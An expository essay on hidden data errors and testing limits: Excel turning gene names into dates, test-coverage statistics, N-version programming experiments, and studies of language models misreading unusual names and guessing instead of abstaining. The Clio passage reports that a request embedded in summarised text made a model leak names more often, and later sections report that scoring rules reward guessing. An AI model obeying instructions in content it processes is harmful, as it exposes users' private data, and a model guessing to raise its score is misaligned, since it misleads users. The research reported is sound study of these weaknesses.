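Some of the errors would not have occurred on a computer set to English. In a few papers the gene AGO2 had become Aug-02, probably because Excel was set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese and read AGO as *agosto*. MEI1 had become May-01, which fits the Dutch word for May, and TAMM41 had become Jan-41, apparently from *tammikuu*, the Finnish for January. A geneticist in London can therefore check that Excel leaves a gene list unchanged, send the list to a colleague in Milan as a text file, and get it back with a gene name changed to a date.

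### Renaming genes and changing the software

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves the names of human genes, first told researchers how to change their Excel settings, but realised that it could not reach everybody who lists genes in Excel, according to its *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020). During 2019 it changed the names instead. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, MARCH1 became MARCHF1, MARC1 became MTARC1 and DEC1 became DELEC1, along with the rest of their families. Progress Educational Trust puts the total at 27 genes. Researchers who published on these genes had mixed views, and HGNC needed several rounds of consultation before it made the changes.

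The new names should prevent many future errors. *HGNChelper* (Oh, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2020) cites an HGNC announcement that it had changed every symbol Excel turns into a date, but Excel still converts AGO2 under some language settings. Other species also have vulnerable names. When Abeysooriya and colleagues loaded the gene names of animals, plants, fungi and other organisms from a public database into Excel, 1,544 names from 104 species or strains became dates. Renaming also doesn't correct tables that are already online. SSPsyGene's *How the Gene-Symbol Parser Works*, the documentation for a gene database, still lists 9-Sep among the forms of SEPTIN9 found in incoming data.

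Switching to another spreadsheet program can help, but the advice on which one to use went out of date within five years. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues reported that Google Sheets did not convert gene names they typed or pasted in, and that LibreOffice had no way to turn conversion off permanently. By 2021, Google Sheets converted them as Excel did, while LibreOffice and another free program, Gnumeric, did not. Abeysooriya and colleagues prefer that researchers write their analyses in a programming language such as Python or R, which doesn't make these conversions and leaves a record of each step.

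Zeeberg and colleagues asked in 2004 for conversion to be off unless the user turned it on. Microsoft added its first controls in 2022, for leading zeros, long numbers and the letter E, but Office Watch pointed out that MARCH1 would still become a date. Microsoft said in *Control data conversions in Excel* that it was not changing the defaults. In October 2023, Fifadra (2023) announced on behalf of the Excel team, in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, an option that let all users stop date conversion. Another setting makes Excel warn the user before it converts data in a text file and offer to open the file unchanged.

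The warning is arguably the better option, because it lets a person act on a failure that would otherwise be silent. But both options have gaps. The date option has no effect while a macro (a small program inside a spreadsheet) is running. Microsoft's current help page, *Set automatic data conversions*, adds that Excel may still convert text with a space or hyphen, such as JAN-1. Several users commented under Fifadra's announcement that Excel kept converting their data even with all automatic conversions switched off, though their comments don't give enough detail to identify the cause. The larger weakness is that conversion remains the default, so the option protects only people who already know about the problem, and HGNC had given up on reaching everyone.

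The rate had not clearly fallen by the middle of 2022. Koh, Ooi and colleagues (2022), in *Gene Updater*, collected files published that June in a group of major journals and found date errors in 28 of the 81 that contained gene symbols, or 34.6%. They counted files instead of papers, and 18 of the 28 came from *Nature Communications*. With so few files, chance could move the figure by ten percentage points in either direction. They also cite monthly reports from Ziemann's laboratory, which put the number of affected papers at roughly 50 to 100 a month. That is no improvement on the 2020 total in the table, which works out at 58 a month, although the number of papers with gene lists may have grown. There seems to be no full screen of papers published after 2020, and none of these figures is recent enough to reflect Microsoft's option for dates.

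### Whether the errors change any conclusions

Some geneticists reply that these errors matter very little, because about 30 genes out of 44,000 have names that can turn into dates, and losing them will rarely overturn the result of a study that covers the whole genome. Abeysooriya and colleagues, who attribute a version of this argument to a 2016 editorial in *Nature Genetics*, answer that if these errors get past authors, reviewers and editors, other errors in the same files probably do too. They don't list papers with wrong conclusions.

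The objection is probably right about most papers. It is weaker for studies of particular groups of genes, because most of the 30 vulnerable genes belong to two families. Koh and colleagues found that one of these families, the septins, is concentrated in processes such as cell division. Researchers often test whether the genes involved in a process are unusually active as a group, by matching gene symbols against a database. If Excel has converted the septin symbols, the whole family fails to match. Koh and colleagues showed that this can happen, but not that it has changed a published finding.

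The argument that other errors also go unnoticed is persuasive because the dates are so easy to find. Sorting the column brings them to the top, and Ziemann and colleagues found some in the first few lines of a file. If nobody noticed those, nobody is likely to have noticed a wrong number further down. However, we can't estimate from this how many wrong numbers there are. The best evidence the team cites comes from other kinds of spreadsheets. In a sample of 50 in use at businesses, for example, only seven were free of errors. The team also describes a biomedical study in which a mistake shifted a whole set of sample labels by one position, completely changing results that were meant to justify the choice of drugs for patients in a clinical trial.

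### What the counts leave out

Opening each suspect file removed false alarms from the totals but couldn't catch errors the software had missed. Both screens missed gene lists that ran across a row instead of down a column, and the second covered only papers that were free to read. Neither could detect a gene that had disappeared altogether. If a researcher's software rejects 2-Sep as an unknown gene and the researcher publishes the remaining genes, the list shows no sign of the error.

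A date in a column of genes is also unusually easy to notice. Excel keeps only the first 15 digits of a long number and replaces the rest with zeros, so 12345678901234567890 becomes 12345678901234500000. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* warns that this kind of rounding can affect the barcodes on patients' specimens. Two specimens whose barcodes differ only after the 15th digit would then have the same number. A rounded barcode still looks plausible, like the eights that Xerox's copiers put in place of sixes, and a search for dates would not find it.

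Spreadsheet-style conversions also appear in the reference answers of a benchmark. Researchers use Rayyan, a table of bibliographic records, to measure how well programs, including language models, clean up messy data. They compare a program's output with a reference version that is supposed to be correct. According to *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026), the reference version contains Jun-70 where the messy version has 70-6, an ordinary abbreviation for pages 70 to 76. The two versions disagree about page numbers in 32 records, and in 31 of them the reference has a month. The study was able to match 18 of the 32 by title to an outside record of the publication. The reference was wrong in all 18, and the messy version was right in 17. A program therefore scores higher if it changes 70-6 to Jun-70 than if it leaves the correct page numbers alone.

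## Why testing misses cases nobody foresaw

Ziemann and colleagues could search for dates among gene names because Zeeberg's team had already reported that Excel turns some gene names into dates. People who test new software have to find errors that nobody has described yet. An unusual input may never come up in the tests, and if it does, the tester may not notice that the output is wrong. Writing a second program to check the first catches fewer errors than one might expect, because different programmers tend to make the same mistakes.

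### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a booking system gets a fraction p of bookings wrong. A tester runs n bookings, chosen at random from the *operational distribution*, the mix of inputs the system receives in real use. Each booking passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to about 5% when pn reaches 3. If no booking fails, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

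If a booking system handles 10,000 test bookings without an error, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an airline that takes a million bookings a year could still get 300 of them wrong. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would pass the test one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system is good enough, which also depends on what the tester knew about it beforehand.

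A system can pass a large set of tests and still fail often. NATS's software handled roughly three million flight plans a year. If the 400,000 plans that the rewritten version passed had been a random sample, they would have set an upper limit of 1 in 133,000 on the failure rate, which still allows about 22 stoppages a year.

Testing becomes impractical for software that must almost never fail. Civil aviation often requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Such a strict limit is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

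In the 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long life-critical software would have to be tested before it failed. If the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for over 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

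Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs slowly. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. But flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate saves no time. Butler and Finelli add that slow systems usually need more computing time for each input, and that someone also has to determine whether each answer is right.

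Fixing the faults that testing reveals brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of failures during the testing of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In data from several large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so tests passed before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired program.

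### A long tail of odd bookings

Most kinds of odd input are rare, but together they may make up a good part of the traffic. For example, a booking system might receive 1,000 kinds of odd booking, each occurring once in 20,000 bookings. One might be a first name ending in the letters of a title, and another a passenger born over 100 years ago. Together, the 1,000 kinds would account for 5% of bookings.

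Suppose there are 1,000 odd kinds of booking, each making up one in 20,000 bookings, and a tester takes a random sample of 10,000 bookings. The chance that the sample misses a given kind is (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000, or about 0.607, so it will miss about 607 of the 1,000 kinds. Those kinds make up about 3% of future traffic. The sample will contain about 500 odd bookings, which may give the tester false confidence that it covered them well. Even if the programmers correct the handling of every kind in the sample, about three-fifths of the odd traffic will still be kinds that nobody has tested.

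The tester can estimate this missing share without knowing what the missing kinds are, by counting the kinds that appear exactly once and dividing by the sample size. The method is named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. In the example, about 303 kinds appear once in a sample of 10,000, so the estimated missing share is about 3%.

| Bookings sampled | Kinds missed | Share of future traffic missed | Kinds seen exactly once | Good–Turing estimate |
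| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 607 | 3.0% | 303 | 3.0% |
| 20,000 | 368 | 1.8% | 368 | 1.8% |
| 60,000 | 50 | 0.25% | 149 | 0.25% |

To see why this works, take a kind that makes up a fraction q of bookings. It appears exactly once in n bookings with probability nq(1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing by n leaves q(1 − q)^(n−1), which is almost exactly q multiplied by the chance of missing that kind. Adding this over all kinds gives the expected share of bookings that belong to kinds the sample missed. The kinds don't have to be equally common, because the argument holds for each separately.

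By the 3/n rule, a sample of 60,000 bookings has a 95% chance of including any particular kind, so it still misses about 50 of the 1,000 kinds. The tester would need nearly 200,000 bookings to have a 95% chance of including all of them.

The estimate depends on the tester recognising odd bookings. A tester who looks only at the stored records would count a ticket for Mr A. Eladawy as ordinary. If the tester recognises only half of the 1,000 kinds, about 152 of them will appear once, and the estimate will be 1.5% although the sample still misses 3%. A tester who recognises none will get an estimate of zero and may conclude that the sample misses nothing.

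The estimate also fails if the traffic changes. Adult women with the title Miss were presumably rare where TUI's programmers worked but common on its British flights, and no calculation from the old traffic could have predicted that. Littlewood and Strigini warn more generally that a measured failure rate applies to a program in a particular environment, and that engineers had no method for using it to estimate the rate in another.

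### When a wrong answer looks right

Testers also need an oracle, which is a way to recognize when a program has failed, and they call the difficulty of finding one the *oracle problem*. Some programs' answers are easy to check. For example, another program can confirm that a sorted list is in order and contains the same items as the original. For much other software, somebody has to work out the right answer separately, which can take as much effort as writing the program.

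Testers often use a simpler check that catches only some errors, such as whether a name contains forbidden characters. If n tests all pass a check that catches a fraction d of wrong outputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/(nd), compared with 3/n for a check that catches every error. With 10,000 passed tests and a check that catches one error in ten, the limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the check catches no errors of a certain kind, the tests give no limit on how often that kind occurs.

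For a plausible wrong output, d is close to zero. The first name "A" satisfies every rule about names, and an area of 14 square metres satisfies every rule about rooms. Running more tests doesn't help, because the tester would mark these wrong answers as correct too.

Faster computers have made this problem more important. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, twenty years after their original paper, that engineers could simulate far more tests than before, so doubts about the oracle and the test equipment increasingly limited what the tests could show. They also objected to colleagues who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because they had argued that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

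### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

One way to get an oracle is to have several teams write the same program and compare the answers. In *N-version programming*, each team writes a version from one specification, a document that states what the program must do. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million and their failures are unrelated, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion.

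Engineers were already comparing the results of two programs to detect errors in the 1980s. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed for long enough. Railway signals in the Gothenburg area turned red when two programs gave different results. Some researchers also proposed testing two versions against each other, so that nobody would have to work out the correct answers.

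In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for an imaginary missile defence system. The program had to check radar points and a set of parameters against 15 conditions, most of them geometrical, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

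Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Twenty-three of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. The worst program failed on 9,656 inputs, nearly 1%, and a program with that failure rate still has a one-in-seven chance of passing 200 tests.

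Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, and eight failed together on two. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had identified involved programs from both universities, so they probably did not come from habits that students picked up at one university.

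One of these faults is a typical missed edge case. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and one method is to measure the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case, where the point at the corner lies between the other two. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but can give different answers when the program rounds its numbers.

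Typing errors were less likely to coincide. One student wrote `y[i]` where the program needed `y[j]`, which caused 1,297 failures in that program alone. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary tests may catch most one-off slips and leave behind the misconceptions that programmers share. If so, testing could make a set of programs more reliable but also more alike in their remaining faults. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies this trade-off mathematically.

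### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had tested careless programming. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, by Knight and Leveson, quotes their objections to the small problem, the student programmers, the lack of a strict development method and the use of only 200 acceptance tests. The critics expected better practice to remove most of the shared faults before the programs went into use.

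Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only screened entries to the experiment. The students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier study by one of the critics, although the inputs in that study may have been deliberately difficult. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults without measuring how often the programs failed together, which matters because two different faults can cause failures on the same input.

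The reply is partisan, but the critics had not published the data their central claim needed. The better evidence is a larger experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 test inputs. Its research group, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected independence. The complaint about scale is harder to dismiss, because the 1986 programs had at most about 1,000 lines, but nobody had shown that programmers share fewer misconceptions on larger problems.

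In Knight and Leveson's experiment, majority voting made the system about 17 times more reliable, but the theory engineers had been using predicted an improvement of several hundred times. Groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for an average single program. The individual failure counts imply that independent programs would have failed together on about one in a million. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, also finds clear evidence of some gain over a single version.

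In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They gave the 1986 specification to five coding systems running 23 language models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

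The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that covers the points. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority votes among three of the programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues present this as strong evidence for the method, but one program accounted for 56% of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program falls to about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. A better acceptance test might have removed it with less effort.

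Ron and colleagues also ran into the oracle problem. The specification left open which of two methods to use for measuring an angle, and with rounded numbers the two sometimes gave different answers. Their reference program used one method, so some programs that used the other counted as failures. Whether these programs were wrong depends on what the specification meant.

### Why separate authors fail together

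Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programmers who never communicate can write programs that fail on the same inputs. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would get x wrong. θ(x) is zero for easy inputs and higher for difficult ones. The average of θ over the operational distribution is the failure rate of a typical program.

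If θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen author's program fails on input x, then two such programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. If the failures were independent, it would equal the square of the average alone. The failures are therefore independent only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally difficult. A forgotten case, like the angle of 180 degrees, breaks this condition because programs are more likely to fail on it than on other inputs.

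Suppose that two programs each fail with probability 0.5 on the same 1% of inputs, and never on the rest. Each then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.5% of 0.5% of inputs, or 0.0025%. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the 1%, or 0.25%, which is 100 times as many. Testing the programs by comparing their outputs would miss up to half of the first one's failures, because the second fails on the same input half the time and may give the same wrong answer.

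A majority vote among three programs may not help either. The table shows the failure rate for different values of θ on the difficult 1% of inputs.

| θ on the difficult 1% | One program | Three programs voting | Three, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.028% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0075% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.65% | 0.011% |

If most programmers would get an input wrong, adding more programs makes it more likely that the wrong answer wins the vote. Eckhardt and Lee thought such inputs would be unusual. In another of their examples, no more than 10% of programmers would get any given input wrong, but it still took 17 versions to push the failure rate below one in a billion. Five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee invented the distributions in these examples for illustration, because nobody had measured real ones.

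NATS's backup was an extreme case of a shared blind spot because it was a second copy of the same software. Testers can also share a programmer's blind spot. TUI's acceptance tests, for example, contained no scenario about titles. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. They suggest that the people who devise tests make the same mistakes as the people who write the code.

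### What a formal proof adds

A *formal proof* shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input. An engineer writes the specification in precise notation, describes what each step of the program does, and uses logic to show that no permitted input can lead to a forbidden result. The proof covers a case that occurs once in a billion inputs as well as one that occurs every day. Trying to prove the program correct would also have exposed the forgotten 180 degrees. The program was supposed to check whether three points were in line, so the proof would have failed for the case where the corner lies between the other two points.

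However, a proof can't correct the specification. Suppose a booking system's specification requires it to remove MR from the end of a first name and record it as a title. An engineer could prove that the software does this for every possible name, including Amr, but Eladawy's ticket would still be wrong.

A better specification would have exposed the problem, for example by requiring that the airline receive any first name and title exactly as the agent entered them. Nobody could prove that the system meets this requirement, because the name A with the title MR and the name AMR with no title produce the same entry, ELADAWY/AMR. An engineer attempting the proof would find the ambiguity without anybody having met a passenger called Amr. But somebody would first have to write down the requirement. At NATS, a proof against the formal requirements might have left out the steps that appeared only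 in the guide.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about things outside the program, such as the computer that runs it and the data it receives. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such records, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof deserves. Butler and Finelli argue that for systems with the strictest reliability requirements, experiments can't establish whether proof or N-version programming works better, because failures would be too rare to observe with either method.

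### Evidence other than more tests

Engineers rarely judge a system by its test results alone. They also consider who built it, how they built it, and how similar systems have performed. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine this knowledge with test results. Suppose engineers initially believe there is a 50% chance that a program has no faults, and that a faulty one would fail once in 10,000 inputs. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the probability that the program is faultless rises to 73%, and after 30,000 to 95%. If they had good reason to start at 90%, the first 10,000 tests would raise it to 96%.

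This is a fair answer to anyone who treats 3/n as final, but it works poorly for faults that testers are unlikely to trigger. If a faulty program would fail only once in ten million inputs, 10,000 clean tests barely change the even chance that the program is faultless. The engineers' confidence then depends on what they believed before testing, and Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence about how much good development methods improve the chances of a faultless program.

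A simpler design can make testing and proof more practical. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers can prove things about a system only if they design it with proof in mind, and can calculate its reliability only if it has few interacting parts. Littlewood and Strigini contrast nuclear protection systems, which can in principle consist of a few lines of code, with the sprawling systems used in air traffic control. If booking systems sent the title in a separate field, nobody would have to test the rule about MR on every name in the world. But everyone who exchanges data with those systems would have to support the new field.

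When the input itself is ambiguous, a check needs information that the program doesn't have. If ten teams each wrote a program to read ELADAWY/AMR and all ten programs agreed, their answer would still be a guess. Scanning the passenger's passport at booking would resolve the ambiguity. The scan can fail too, for instance if the scanner misreads a letter, but there is no reason to expect it to fail specifically on names that end in MR.

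## Experiments on how learned components treat unusual inputs

A program with written rules can report an error when an input fits none of them. Many learned components cannot do this, and they calculate an answer for any input in the right format, including an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike the examples engineers used to train them.

### From scores to a confident answer

A classifier might label each name in a text as a person, a place or a mineral. It gives every label a score, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so label i, with score s_i, gets probability e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j). The table shows a rare surname that looks like the name of a country.

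| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 2.0 | 7.4 | 12% |
| Place | 4.0 | 54.6 | 86% |
| Mineral | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3% |

The classifier labels the surname as a place, with a probability of 86%. The probabilities for the three labels must add up to 100%, so the 86% only compares "place" with the other two. It doesn't measure whether the training data contained anything like this word. The probabilities are calculated from a score for each label, and they would stay the same if every score were lowered by 10. A word that fits all three labels badly can therefore get the same 86% as a word that fits one of them well.

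An unusual input can even make the classifier more confident. In the simplest classifiers, each score is a weighted sum of numbers that describe the input, so doubling those numbers doubles the scores. Scores of 4, 8 and 1 would give "place" a probability of 98%.

Engineers could add a label for "none of these", but it works only if the training examples teach the classifier when to give it a high score. If the surname scores 1.0 on the new label, "place" still gets a probability of 82%. Engineers could also have the classifier *abstain* (decline to answer and pass the case to a person or another procedure) whenever the highest probability is below 80%, but it would still label the surname a place because that probability is above the threshold.

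### Patterns that hold only in the training data

The surname gets a high score for "place" because training strengthens any pattern that predicts the right label in the examples, and spelling usually does. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) calls such a pattern a *shortcut* if it works on ordinary tests but fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but failed when the shapes changed corners, because it had learned position instead of shape. A test with the original layout could not have revealed this, because both rules give the same answers there.

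If several rules fit the training data equally well, chance may determine which one a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained many copies of one image classifier on the same pictures, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on the standard test, but their accuracy differed much more on pictures with added distortions, such as pixelation. An engineer who looked only at the standard test would have had no reason to choose one copy over another.

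### Names one letter away from something else

A more recent experiment found a similar reliance on spelling in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies use these models to remove personal details from documents, which requires recognising people's names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example using the surname Adomite. Given a text saying that somebody had found "traces of Adomite" at a work site and that the culprit had probably left, popular models classified Adomite as a substance. No substance has that name, but there is a mineral called adamite.

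To find more such names, they searched public name collections and genealogy sites for real names exactly one letter away from a place, a company, a syndrome, a bacterium or a mineral. They removed any name that also belonged to something other than a person. For comparison, they took the 200 most popular American first names of the past century.

They then put each name into five pairs of short sentences that could describe either a person or a thing. For company-like names, one pair mentions working with the named party on a project and adds that "the manager always brings fresh ideas to the table". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted the sentences, and two people checked that they made sense for both a person and a thing. The team ran about 60,000 tests on each of 12 language models, using instructions from an existing privacy tool, and also tested two conventional name detectors. The table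 shows *recall*, the share of names that a system detected, for three of the language models and for Flair, a smaller model built to tag names.

| Names resembling | Number of names | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Flair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places (Canad) | 2,061 | 98% | 87% | 86% | 93% |
| Companies (Versache) | 3,605 | 65% | 59% | 47% | 83% |
| Syndromes (Erlers Danlos) | 5,245 | 97% | 82% | 65% | 84% |
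| Bacteria (Jonesi) | 677 | 93% | 71% | 36% | 81% |
| Minerals (Adomite) | 589 | 58% | 12% | 3% | 41% |
| All five groups | 12,177 | 86% | 72% | 59% | 83% |
| Common names | 200 | 99.6% | 97.4% | 96.2% | 96.5% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flair did almost equally well on common names, but Flair found 41% of the mineral-like names while Gemini found 3%. As with D'Amour's image classifiers, a test on ordinary inputs would not have shown the difference.

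Pham and colleagues report that recall falls by 20–40%, but the drop depends on how one averages the groups. If each group is weighted by its number of names, recall falls by 14 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 37 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Recall did not fall for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but it found only 87% of the common names, and over 4% of the names it reported were not in the text.

The wording of the sentences explains part of the difference between groups. Sentences for place-like names use "she", which strongly suggests that the name belongs to a person, while those for mineral-like names use only "the subject", so even a careful reader would have to guess. In a survey of 204 people, respondents recognised 66% of a selection of names that the models often got wrong, but only 33% of the mineral-like ones. They also mistook 40% of the well-known places, companies and other things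 for people. The mineral results are therefore weak evidence that the models misread the context, but they still matter for privacy, because a tool that removes names should remove doubtful ones too.

The type of mistake also matters. If a model labels Versache as a company, a tool that removes company names will still delete it. GPT-4o left 84% of the mineral-like names out of its results. This failure is silent because a person who checks only what the tool found would never see the missing names.

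To see how this could affect a working system, the team tested parts of Clio, which Anthropic uses to study how people use its Claude models without staff reading the conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out proper nouns. Clio then groups similar summaries, drops small groups, and has Claude rate how well a description of each remaining group protects privacy. The team used Clio's published instructions and simulated conversations in which a user wanted a sentence paraphrased. On average, 3.9% of the summaries contained the ambiguous name. When the user also asked the chatbot to keep the name intact "even if it looks like a typo", the figure rose to 18.2%. The request evidently affected the summary, even though it was part of the text to be summarised.

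Names leaked more often only when an ambiguous name was combined with the extra request. Unusual spelling alone did not raise the rate. Common names leaked in 7.6% of summaries with or without the request, mostly because some of them, such as Austin and Virginia, are also places. Claude's privacy rating caught many of the leaks, but in about 10% of them the rating was no lower than before, compared with under 1% for common names. The team didn't test the step that drops small groups, so we can't tell from the experiment how often a real user's name would get through.

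Giving the models a warning about unusual names and one worked example, a woman called Italys, raised recall from 78% to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 86% to 92% for GPT-5-mini. But whoever writes the warning has to know about the weakness, and one warning doesn't cover every kind of personal data. GPT-5-mini found 37% of Reddit usernames that read like ordinary phrases, such as too-old-for-this, and 65% with the warning and example. Without either, it found 87% of the usernames of very active accounts.

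Newer models do much better but still miss some ambiguous names. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report recall of 92–93% on these names for Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, compared with 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two newer models made almost no errors on common names. Pham and colleagues conclude that their benchmark has to become harder.

### Why language models guess

Language models also use softmax, which gives a probability for every possible next word or part of a word at each step. A language model can write "I don't know" because its output isn't limited to a fixed set of labels, but it often gives a wrong answer instead. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for and got three different expansions, all wrong. One was the name of an investment fund, and the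 chatbot added the stock exchange it supposedly traded on.

The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) begins its explanation with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can learn it only from a text that mentions it. The Good–Turing method uses the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how often a question will be about someone whose birthday isn't there. A guess at such a birthday is right about one time in 365.

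Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from this first stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Allowing for chance lowers the exact minimum to about 18% for 100 million training examples. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. Later training can break that match and teach the model to abstain.

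Most tests discourage abstention. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that was minimal.

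A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer loses L points, an answer that is right with probability p scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points the threshold is 75%, and with nine it is 90%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.

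Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple way to reduce errors on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered each question twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores with and without the penalty, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
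| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5's share of right answers fell by 7 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 30. Most users would welcome that trade, but it would lower the model's score in a ranking based on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. When they did this in their tests, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. But stating the penalty was not enough on its own. When the question stated a penalty of three or nine points for each wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

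These results show that common scoring rules favour guessing, but not how much of the guessing the rules cause, because the study didn't compare models trained under different rules. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, the proposed remedy is also limited in practice because people rarely tell a chatbot how bad a wrong answer would be for them.

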